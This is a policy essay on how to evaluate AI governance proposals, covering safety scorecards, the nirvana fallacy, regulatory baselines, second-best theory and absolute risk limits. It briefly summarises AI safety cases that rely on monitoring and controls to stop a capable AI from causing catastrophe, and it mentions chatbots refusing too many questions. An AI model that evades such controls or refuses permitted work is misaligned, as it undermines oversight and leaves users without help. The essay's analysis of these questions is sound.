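Governments are harder to compare because they spread AI policy over statutes, strategies, guidance and budgets. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring all of a country's official AI policies together, as they stand on a fixed date. Its 25 criteria fall into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social effects. Raters break each criterion into smaller questions and answer them on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), citing the provision behind each score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because nobody has translated the guidance, they leave the item unscored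 instead of giving it a 1.

One of these questions concerns legal force. Judged only on their main AI-specific documents, the European Union and South Korea would each get a 5 for their binding AI laws, and Singapore would get a 2 for its detailed but voluntary framework. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that these scores do not measure which policy is better. They have not yet scored any country in full.

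*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents software for analysing AI bills in bulk. The software scores each bill on five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each aim has its own weighted rubric, with 31 lines across all five. Under safety and security, for instance, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

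The software splits a bill into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts each passage and each line of the rubric into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each line, the software then finds the most similar passage and uses that similarity as the score, so a long bill can score well on a line with only one relevant passage.

These scores show what a bill is about, but the software can't distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it or grant exemptions from it. A bill that freed companies from safety testing could score well on testing. Carvão and colleagues say that they measure relevance and leave users to judge whether a bill is any good. The software also has trouble separating some of the aims. The 20 documents that the team chose as models of safety policy averaged 53.3 out of 100 for safety and security, and 54.7 for national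 security. The team argues that the overlap is real, because cybersecurity serves both aims. They may well be right, but a legislator looking for safety bills would also get many defence bills.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements, ranging from software that advises American judges on sentencing to AI companies' voluntary commitments, against the six conditions for legitimate authority described earlier. It rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each condition, and gives no totals. The sentencing software, for example, is adequate on correction, because courts and states can restrict or withdraw it. It is strained on accountability, because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining it.

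### Compared with what, and according to whom?

| Scorecard | What it rates | What the score is relative to | Agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 company frameworks | Practice in other high-risk industries, with the best of the 12 as a second comparison | Reviewers revised scores until few disagreements remained; no statistic |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | The panel's absolute standards of good practice | Individual grades are confidential; no statistic |
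| Prabhakar and colleagues | A country's AI policies | An imagined set of policies that specifies everything | Test planned, not yet run |
| Carvão and colleagues | The text of a bill | The wording of the rubric | No test with human raters |
| Rost | Six existing arrangements | Conditions drawn from political theory | Only one rater |

None of the five reports a statistical test of whether independent human raters would give the same scores. Prabhakar and colleagues at least specify one. Two raters score the same policies separately, before they discuss them, and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

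kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters match on 70% of items and would have matched on 40% by luck, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck. Weighted kappa, the version recommended for a five-point scale, treats scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

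At SaferAI, colleagues discuss their scores until they mostly agree. This may produce better scores, but it can't replace testing whether another team would reach the same ones. Different raters could easily erase Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but probably not its 26-point lead over Cohere.

Two examples suggest how much raters can differ. In the Index's governance domain, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Carvão and colleagues gave several commercial AI models the same rubric and instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the AI provisions of an American defence bill a national security score of 71 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 39. Legislative staff who use chatbots to score bills should probably compare results from more than one.

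### Adding up the parts

Suppose two proposals for an international agreement each have four parts: finding AI chips, inspecting data centres, testing models and punishing violations. The numbers below, invented for illustration, are the chances that each part works.

| | Finding chips | Inspecting | Testing | Punishing | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
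| Proposal Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

X has the higher average score, but Y has the higher product. The product is the chance that the whole agreement works, if it needs all four parts and they fail independently. X's inspectors would catch nearly every cheater, but the cheaters would face almost no consequences.

If any one part were enough, the order would flip again, because at least one part of X works in 99.9% of cases, against 97.4% for Y. So choosing the right way to combine the scores requires knowing how the parts of the proposal depend on each other, and a list of criteria doesn't contain that information. Weights can only partly make up for this. On a weighted average, X keeps its lead until punishment counts for more than 37.5% of the total.

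SaferAI's own results show the same effect. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% on the four dimensions, and Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. Anthropic has the higher average, but multiplying the scores puts OpenAI narrowly ahead, by 0.0119 to 0.0110, because its scores are more even. These products are not probabilities, since 50% on this scale means only that a framework covers a topic moderately well. But if a company with excellent governance can still cause a disaster by failing to analyse its risks, there is a case for rewarding even scores.

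An average can also hide one terrible result. Under the default weights of Prabhakar and colleagues, a country with a 1 for safety and a 5 in the other four categories would get 4.2 out of 5. They report the categories separately for this reason. They also warn that the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, which is a problem for any average. Rost's rule that one failed condition is enough avoids the problem but doesn't produce a ranking. It is the better approach if some conditions really are minimum requirements.

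### Promises and conduct

The most common complaint about scorecards is that they reward companies for what they write more than for what they do. A company can score well with an excellent framework that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. They also admit that their criteria mostly measure whether a process exists, so a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

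They reply that a framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company tried once. An earlier version of their study counted all public documents, and they narrowed it partly because large companies publish more. They also chose practices they think companies ought to disclose, so a low score shows that the framework, judged by what it says, is inadequate. This is a good defence of using the scores to judge frameworks, but the scores don't show which company is safest. The team accepts that outsiders can't find that out without independent audits.

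The Index looks at conduct, but it depends on what companies and journalists reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Institute left this out, though it matters a great deal.

### Whose weights?

Another objection is that weights hide value judgements behind a number. If existential safety made up half of the Index and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic's C+ would fall to a C. Many people who worry about superintelligence would want existential safety to count for more than half.

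Carvão and colleagues agree that no set of weights is neutral, and they publish theirs, along with their code, so that users can change them. But the 24 specialists they interviewed about the rubrics found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. If people who work on AI policy can't say whether whistleblowers should get a weight of 10% or 15%, most users will leave the settings alone.

Prabhakar and colleagues use equal weights by default, and require anyone who prefers different weights to declare them before scoring. This stops raters from adjusting the weights until their favourite proposal wins. But equal weights are value judgements too, and some seem accidental. The categories count equally, but the rights category has four criteria and the feasibility category has six, so privacy counts for 5% of the total and enforceability for 3.3%.

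The Index's experts don't use fixed weights within a domain. They can emphasize whatever seems most dangerous, but readers can't see what they emphasized.

### Writing to the test

Scorecards also show companies how to raise their scores. SaferAI suggests improvements for every criterion, and the Future of Life Institute lists changes that would raise each company's grade "with relatively modest effort". G42 came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. That help may have contributed to G42's high rank, though its framework may also simply be good. Long rubrics may similarly influence laws. One specialist told Carvão and colleagues that a rubric with many lines could encourage governments to intervene too much, because every extra provision can add to the score.

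The scorers mostly want companies to respond to their scores. The Future of Life Institute says the Index exists partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical. They also give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", so a company has to make commitments to score well. A promise written only to please the scorers could become expensive, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation.

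This gives companies a reason to promise less, and some have already done so. SaferAI's team gave the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework 50%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to pause development if safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and according to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments.

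## Why compare a proposal with real alternatives?

A low score shows that a company's safety framework falls short of some standard, but not that any other arrangement would do better. Suppose a government reads that the best framework earned 34% and decides to write the companies' safety rules itself. Its own rules might earn 20% or 60% on the same criteria, and it can't learn which from the companies' scores.

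The economist Harold Demsetz described this mistake in a 1969 article, "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". He complained that economists who wrote about public policy tended to compare an existing institution with an ideal, find a gap, and conclude that the institution was inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach", and most economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz preferred to ask which of the real alternatives would best handle the problem. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) discusses a passage in which he still allows people to measure every practical option against an ideal, provided that they then choose the option closest to it.

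### Demsetz's three fallacies

Demsetz's main example was a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in invention because research is risky, so the best allocation would require the government or another nonprofit body to pay for research. *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, covers Demsetz's reply and the three fallacies he found.

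The "grass is always greener" fallacy is rejecting an existing arrangement without examining its replacement. Arrow looked closely at the market but, according to Demsetz, mostly assumed that the government would do better. The Fraser Institute compares him to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second. A council makes the same mistake if it drops a bus company for running late without checking whether the new operator's buses are punctual.

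The "free lunch" fallacy is to assume that an improvement costs nothing. Arrow pointed out that inventors couldn't fully protect themselves against risk because there were no markets for some of the necessary contracts. Demsetz replied that such contracts cost money to create and sell, and that nothing is wasted by going without them if they cost more than they are worth. Similarly, it isn't inefficient for miners to leave iron ore in the ground when it is too expensive to bring up.

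The "people could be different" fallacy is to compare real people with better-behaved ones. Insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Insurers would cover more if customers were always careful. Since they aren't, Demsetz counts their carelessness as one more cost of providing insurance. An office manager makes the same error by abolishing the cleaning rota because the kitchen would stay clean if everyone washed up.

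None of this proves that markets work best. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes a passage in which Demsetz concedes that a better arrangement may exist. Demsetz insists only that someone has to examine it.

His free-lunch argument is easy to take too far. Demsetz wrote "let me suppose" before saying that the missing contracts cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute chapter treats this as fact and calls their absence a "market success", on the grounds that markets weed out whatever costs more than its value. By that reasoning, nothing that is missing could be worth having. Yet the chapter also mentions that the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, four years after Demsetz's article. The exchange was evidently worth creating by then, so its absence in 1969 was weak evidence against the idea.

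The academic blog Crooked Timber (2015) argues that if there were literally no free lunches, humanity could never have risen above subsistence, because every technological advance produces more from less. Better policies can also produce more from less. Some AI rules may come close to a free lunch, such as requiring a company to publish a test report it has already written. A critic of such a rule has to identify the hidden cost, since it may be very small.

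### Outcomes with and without the proposal

Demsetz's approach comes down to one subtraction, which the analyst repeats for each option:

net benefit = expected outcome with the proposal − expected outcome without it

"Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The second term is the baseline.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government wants to reduce large AI-enabled frauds that each cause $100 million in damage. It could license AI developers, which would prevent three-eighths of the frauds and cost $200 million a year. Or it could require developers to buy insurance, which would prevent a quarter of the frauds and cost $50 million a year. The table shows the yearly total of damage and policy costs, in millions of dollars, for three baselines.

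| Frauds a year without a new policy | Total, no new policy | Total, licensing | Total, insurance | Net benefit of licensing | Net benefit of insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 400 | 450 | 350 | −50 | 50 |
| 8 | 800 | 700 | 650 | 100 | 150 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 400 | 350 |

Every cell in the table falls short of an ideal of no fraud at no cost, so the subtraction is more useful. If there would otherwise be eight frauds a year, both policies are better than nothing, and insurance is better than licensing. Licensing does more harm than good at four frauds a year but is the best option above 12. Someone who knows exactly what each policy does can therefore still choose the wrong one if they misjudge how many frauds there would be without it.

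### Baselines in American and British policy

American agencies have had to make this comparison for decades. The guidance is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (January 2025) required OMB to reinstate it. OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the 2003 version remains in force. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still supports an update, with some caveats.

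The change of version matters less here than for other parts of the analysis, because both versions start from a "no action" baseline, though even that can be ambiguous. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report serious incidents within three days, and an agency then writes a rule that repeats the requirement and adds a standard form. If the baseline is the world before the law, the analysis attributes the benefits and costs of all the reporting to the rule. If the baseline includes the law, the analysis covers only the form. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that the 2003 circular allows the second approach for the parts of a rule where the agency has discretion, if the agency can separate them out.

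Agencies have often done a poor job of describing the baseline, meaning what would happen without a proposed regulation. The Mercatus Center graded the baselines in 72 analyses from 2008 to 2010, and they averaged 2.4 out of 5. Fifteen got a 1, which suggests that the agency asserted a baseline without evidence, and four got a zero. If agencies struggled to describe baselines for fairly ordinary regulations, they will probably find it harder to describe one for an AI treaty.

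British departments must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending, and they use it for regulations too. It calls the baseline "business as usual" and recommends a shortlist of about five options:

- business as usual, which stays on the list even if it is unacceptable;
- a "do minimum" that just achieves the objectives;
- the option that looks best so far;
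- a more ambitious version of that option;
- a less ambitious version of it.

The do-minimum option is meant to expose what officials call gold plating, extra features that aren't worth their cost. For example, a department that wanted a new AI testing laboratory might have to explain why it couldn't pay an existing one to do the tests.

Under business as usual, companies and public bodies carry on pursuing their aims with the money they have, so a baseline for AI policy should include the safety work that developers would do anyway. The Green Book warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and underestimating them does the opposite. It also tells officials to report the costs and benefits of business as usual in full, rather than setting them to zero and listing only how the other options differ. Otherwise readers can easily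 forget that carrying on has costs too.

The Green Book recommends against choosing between options by simple "weighting and scoring", because the method lacks an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent. The same objections could be raised against AI scorecards.

### Zhang's case against AI proposals

*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) finds all three of Demsetz's fallacies in proposals for regulating AI. The paper criticises the proposals' reasoning but leaves open whether their conclusions are right. Its examples vary a lot in quality.

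The first is human oversight, where a rule requires a person to check an AI's decisions. Zhang rightly says that the AI's mistakes aren't enough to justify this, because the person might make more. In a footnote, Zhang cites a 2022 article by Ben Green as finding that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that they can't, which supports Zhang's point, so the quotation seems to have lost a negative. Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show that any human oversight works before they rely on it. A proper comparison here therefore supports replacing the oversight rule with a stricter one, not loosening regulation.

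Zhang also criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Zhang objects that the raters are subjective, and that Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of a female pope and Black Vikings after training meant to make it more inclusive. These objections show that human feedback falls short of an ideal, which is Demsetz's nirvana approach again. The real alternative is a model trained without human feedback. OpenAI compared the two in a 2022 paper that Zhang cites. The human judges, who were also subjective, preferred the answers of a small model trained with feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger trained without it.

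The paper is more convincing when it asks why a government would control AI risks better than companies do. Supporters of licensing and compulsory audits often describe the companies' failings at length and say little about officials' lack of expertise or slow reactions. But Zhang then compares real governments with an ideal market, claiming that companies under sufficient market pressure will keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The paper's narrower claim, that self-regulation works when users can see the improvement and want it, is more plausible. For example, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within days of the public mocking them. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes won't notice whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, so customers give the company much less reason to fix that.

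Licensing also adds a check to whatever the company already does. Officials who know less than the company's engineers can still be useful if they catch something the engineers missed or had a reason to ignore.

Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which lists many kinds of forbidden content. Zhang argues that the authorities "did not realize" that so high a standard would make chatbots refuse too many questions. These refusals do hurt users, but the paper gives no evidence that officials overlooked them. Officials may have wanted the refusals, at least on politics. The April 2023 draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version required effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, which suggests that officials did weigh the drawbacks of a strict standard.

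The third fallacy transfers least well to AI. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that developers should have a legal duty to make language models tell the truth. Zhang replies that people speak carelessly and that models merely repeat what they learn from people. But Demsetz argued that policymakers have to take human nature as given, whereas developers can change how a model behaves. Changing it involves tradeoffs, and it is more useful to ask what those are. The fallacy applies better to plans that depend on officials never tiring or rival governments never cheating.

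Zhang's best example is explainability. Some proposals would require an AI to fully explain its decisions, but nobody can fully explain a human decision either, and people are good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards. If a bank's model is more accurate than its loan officers but harder to explain, banning it could leave borrowers worse off. There is still a case for stricter requirements for the model, because it may handle a million applications, and a single hidden flaw could therefore do far more damage than any loan officer could.

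The paper recommends comparing a world with AI to the real world, where people "can live well" with many risks. There is plenty of history to use in this comparison for bias and misinformation, but nobody has lived with a superintelligence. Applying the comparison to that risk therefore assumes that people could live well with it, which is what the paper needs to show.

### The error in reverse

Opponents of regulation can commit all three fallacies. A critic who lists a licensing scheme's delays and mistakes and concludes that the market should decide hasn't examined how well the market would do. Repealing a rule is also a proposal, so it needs to be compared with keeping the rule.

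The Fraser Institute's chapter also errs here, by holding governments and markets to different standards. It says the existence of American rice subsidies that mostly benefited rich farmers is itself evidence of government inefficiency, yet it treats missing contracts as evidence that the market is working. If a gap in the market is efficient until somebody finds a better real alternative, the rice subsidies should be judged the same way.

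American policy has recently become lopsided in a similar way. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), by Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in the White House office that reviews regulations, describes a memo that the office issued in October 2025. The memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies don't have to quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". It also cuts the time for reviewing deregulation from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for some repeals. The public's confidence that nobody is building a dangerous system in secret is, like freedom, hard to price, and an appraisal that allows unpriced benefits only for deregulation will tend to favour deregulation.

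The January 2025 order has a ten-for-one rule, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for every new one. An AI rule that prevented a disaster would face the same quota as a useless one. Shapiro criticises the two-for-one rule of Trump's first term on the same grounds, because it ignored the benefits of regulation altogether. He also notes that presidents of both parties have overridden analyses they disliked, and that Biden's changes to Circular A-4 generally favoured regulation. He now sees little reason for a president who likes regulation to ask for detailed analysis either.

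### A poor list of options

Comparing proposals can only identify the best option that somebody has thought of. This limit is serious in AI governance because very few plans cover the whole path to superintelligence. The best of five plans may be worse than a sixth that a small team could have designed in a year. If there is time, it is sometimes better to fund the design of another option before choosing.

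This problem occurs even in official appraisals of roads and hospitals. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that business cases typically assess how best to carry out a project, not which project would best help the area. The recommended shortlist of five options only partly fixes this, because three of them can be the same idea at different scales. A shortlist with strict, moderate and loose versions of an AI treaty would fit this pattern and leave out alternatives to a treaty.

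Comparing a plan with weak alternatives makes it look better than it is. A plan with a 30% chance of success looks excellent beside two with a 5% chance each, and the person who favours it often writes the descriptions of the other two. The AI Futures Project, for example, wrote a long, detailed version of its favoured Plan A and much shorter sketches of the alternatives. The Green Book excludes options that miss the objectives from the shortlist, except for business as usual, and this rule removes some of the straw men. A better safeguard would be to have the supporters of each alternative write the strongest version of it, with similar time and money.

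The status quo may also change while people are comparing proposals with it. Suppose the frauds in the invented example double each year, from four to eight to 16. Over three years, insurance would have a total net benefit of $550 million and licensing $450 million. Starting with insurance and switching to licensing in the third year would give $600 million, but that unrealistically assumes switching is free. If it costs more than $50 million, keeping insurance for all three years is better. With AI, the options worth comparing are often sequences like this one, and forecasters disagree about how fast the status quo is changing.

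### The reversal test

People also tend to prefer an arrangement because it is the one they have, which is called status quo bias. In a 2006 paper on whether to enhance human intelligence, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias, the reversal test. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be about the best available. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

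The test can be applied to the pace of AI development by asking someone who opposes slowing it down whether it should go faster. Someone who says yes may be wrong but isn't showing this bias. If they say no, they have to explain why the current pace is best, even though it resulted from chip production, investment and competition between companies, none of which was meant to produce the best pace.

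The reversal test also applies to supporters of a halt, if the quantity is the capability of the best AI systems rather than the speed of progress. If they wouldn't want those systems to be less capable than they are today, they need to explain why today's level is right, just as people who want to continue need to justify going further. Supporters of a halt may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and risk can justify keeping the status quo, and supporters could say that people have some experience with today's models, while a more capable one might do something irreversible.

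Bostrom and Ord add a second step for people who still think that a change in either direction would be bad. Suppose chips suddenly become much cheaper, which would double the pace of AI development, and the government introduces compulsory testing to offset this. Someone who likes the present pace should approve. Some years later chips become expensive again, so the government could restore the old pace by abolishing the testing. Anyone who would keep it anyway has some reason to want compulsory testing today, when chips haven't become cheaper. That reason isn't conclusive, because in the imagined case the testing offices already exist, and keeping them costs less than building them.

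## When is an ideal or a fixed minimum the right standard?

The best available option may still be unacceptable. Suppose the building code requires a bridge to carry 40 tonnes, and three firms bid with designs that would carry 20, 25 and 30. The council should reject all three. It would be applying the code's minimum, not demanding a perfect bridge that costs nothing and never fails.

An ideal describes what would be best, while a fixed minimum separates what is acceptable from what isn't, however poor the other options are. People can easily confuse the two in arguments about AI, because either can lead someone to reject every available plan. Demsetz's objection to judging institutions against an ideal applies much less strongly to a fixed minimum, at least when some real option meets that minimum.

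### Rawls and Sen

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that political philosophers should begin with "ideal theory", which works out the principles of a perfectly just society, assuming that almost everyone follows them and that the society isn't desperately poor. Only then should they ask how to deal with actual injustice. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, identifies three uses that Rawls had for the ideal: to judge existing institutions, to set a long-term target for reform, and to help determine which responses to injustice, such as civil disobedience, are permissible.

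The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wrote in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, 2010). It isn't necessary because people can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without agreeing on what a perfectly just one would look like. Similarly, they can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world.

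An ideal isn't sufficient for comparing options because they can fall short of it in different ways. Suppose the ideal is superintelligence that is safe and under democratic control. One plan is fairly safe but leaves the big decisions to two governments, while another gives more people a say but is riskier. A description of the ideal doesn't settle which plan is closer to it.

According to Barrett, Rawls never claimed that people need an ideal to recognise that slavery is unjust. A more serious argument for ideals is that they explain why such judgements are correct, because one society is more just than another if it is closer to the ideal. Barrett replies that the ideal is then unnecessary. If the ideal society has no oppression, and we rank other societies by how much oppression they have, we can do so without referring to the ideal. Barrett thinks ideals can still help people clarify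 what they value, but imagining a terrible society can help just as much. In AI governance, imagining a terrible outcome may be more useful than imagining an ideal one, since people who disagree about utopia mostly agree that human extinction would be bad.

### The theorem of the second best

Trying to achieve as many parts of an ideal as possible, as people often do, can be a mistake. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others is generally no longer desirable, even where possible. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking a chocolate cake and finding that there is no chocolate. The cook should buy a cake or make something else instead of following the rest of the recipe.

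Lancaster's example included one monopoly that nobody could change and another that the government regulated. In a simpler version with invented prices, gas and electricity each cost $10 a unit to supply and would ideally sell for $10, but a gas monopoly charges $15 and the government can't stop it. If the government keeps electricity at $10, a household that values gas at $3 a unit more than electricity will still choose electricity. The household gives up $3 of value per unit, and nobody saves anything, because both fuels cost the same to supply. If electricity were $13, the household would choose gas. If the price goes too high, people will heat their homes too little, so the best price is above $10 but not far above it.

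The same thing can happen in AI governance. Suppose every developer in an ideal regime obeys the same limits and publishes its research. The table gives invented chances of catastrophe.

| | Developers publish their research | Developers keep it secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every developer obeys the limits | 2% | 5% |
| One covert project ignores them | 20% | 12% |

Publishing research reduces the risk when everyone obeys, because outsiders can spot mistakes, but increases it when there is a covert project, because the project can copy what it reads. A government that can't find the project should therefore prefer secrecy, even though this takes it further from the ideal. Plan A, for example, relies on investigators finding nearly all existing chips. If they found far fewer, its research transparency might do more harm than good.

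The theorem is easy to overuse. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that it concerns the ratios between things that trade off against each other, when the value of each depends on the others. It doesn't show that trying to get close to an ideal is always a mistake. If the ideal consists of things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, Schwarz thinks the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. "Save as many lives as possible" is therefore much safer advice than "publish as much research as possible", because saving lives is good in itself, while publishing is only a means and can backfire when another condition fails. But Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem to abstract principles, so an ideal isn't exempt just because it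 doesn't name institutions.

### Climbing the wrong mountain

Defenders of ideal theory have a good reply to Sen's mountain analogy. A hiker who always walks uphill may end up on a foothill and have to climb down to reach the highest peak. Comparing the next few options won't reveal the problem, because each step is an improvement.

Barrett describes two ways this can happen in politics. Two reforms may each be good alone but bad together, or one reform may make a better one harder to achieve later. For example, moving all US frontier AI development into a single guarded laboratory could immediately make theft less likely. But China might treat the laboratory as a weapons programme, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate. A government that eventually wanted a treaty would have some reason to accept worse security for now.

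Nobody can reliably tell which institutions would be ideal. Barrett notes that even the most talented forecasters do little better than chance at social and political predictions much more than ten years ahead. New technology can also change which institutions would be best before anyone has finished building them. Barrett would instead favour reforms that help people learn and leave their options open, such as laws with expiry dates. This is sensible for AI, where ten years is a long time, but expiry dates would also make it easier for a new administration to drop limits on compute, as happened in one of the AI Futures Project's failed games.

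An ideal is therefore a good reason to check whether a reform would block something better, but a weak one for accepting a definite increase in danger today for the sake of a distant goal.

### Absolute limits on risk

Some dangerous industries have fixed numerical minimums. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

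British nuclear regulation has two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means it must keep paying for more safety until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Operators can weigh costs against benefits only below the upper limit. That limit sets a fixed minimum for safety, so cheap electricity can't justify exceeding it.

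Other industries use relative standards. In European transport, for example, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That works well when existing trains are already safe, but a dangerous new technology has no safety record to compare against.

### The limit inside a safety case

Anyone who judges a safety case has to decide how safe is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. Thomas Larsen, one of its co-authors, later co-wrote Plan A.

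In their version, the developer argues that the chance of its AI causing a catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. It can argue in four ways:

- The AI isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even without restrictions.
- The AI might be capable of it, but monitoring and other controls would prevent it.
- The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
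- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. They also recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, as in aviation, so the permanent loss of human control should have a much stricter limit than an accident that kills 50 people.

A limit that sounds strict for one developer over one month can be far too lax for the whole world over many years. Suppose a developer renews its safety case every month and just meets the 0.1% limit each time. If the monthly risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. With five such developers, it is about 45%.

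A similar problem arises when a limit applies to each danger separately. Four independent dangers with a 0.5% chance each would all pass a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 2%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often give no method for judging the total.

### Why hold AI developers to a limit?

The simplest argument for a fixed minimum is that an AI catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk and might have gained little from the technology. We don't usually let a factory poison a town just because a competitor's factory is worse.

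A fixed limit also prevents a gradual rise in risk that relative standards can miss. Many developers assess "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baseline might be what people can do without AI, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a competitor's model already provides the same help, Meta's model adds little risk by this measure.

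Suppose regulators allow any model that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Ten models in a row could each add half a point and pass, raising the yearly risk by five points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

SaferAI's study found that AI companies have so far mostly avoided setting limits on risk itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that 16 developers signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. But the frameworks companies have published since usually rely on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The risk from that ability also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how quickly a country could produce a vaccine.

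The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring developers to include a safety margin in case their tests miss something or their protections fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. The Global Call for AI Red Lines advocates clear, verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone should find unacceptable.

### Three plans and a 1% limit

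Suppose a government has three plans for building superintelligence. An open race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, a set of rules for companies would reduce that to 20%, and a joint project with a rival country would reduce it to 15%. The government's limit for this risk is 1%. The joint project is the best of the three, with half the risk of the race, but its risk is still 15 times the limit.

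These figures are invented, though the 15% matches Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk under Plan A. A limit of 1% isn't especially strict. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the 1% is spread over ten years, each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

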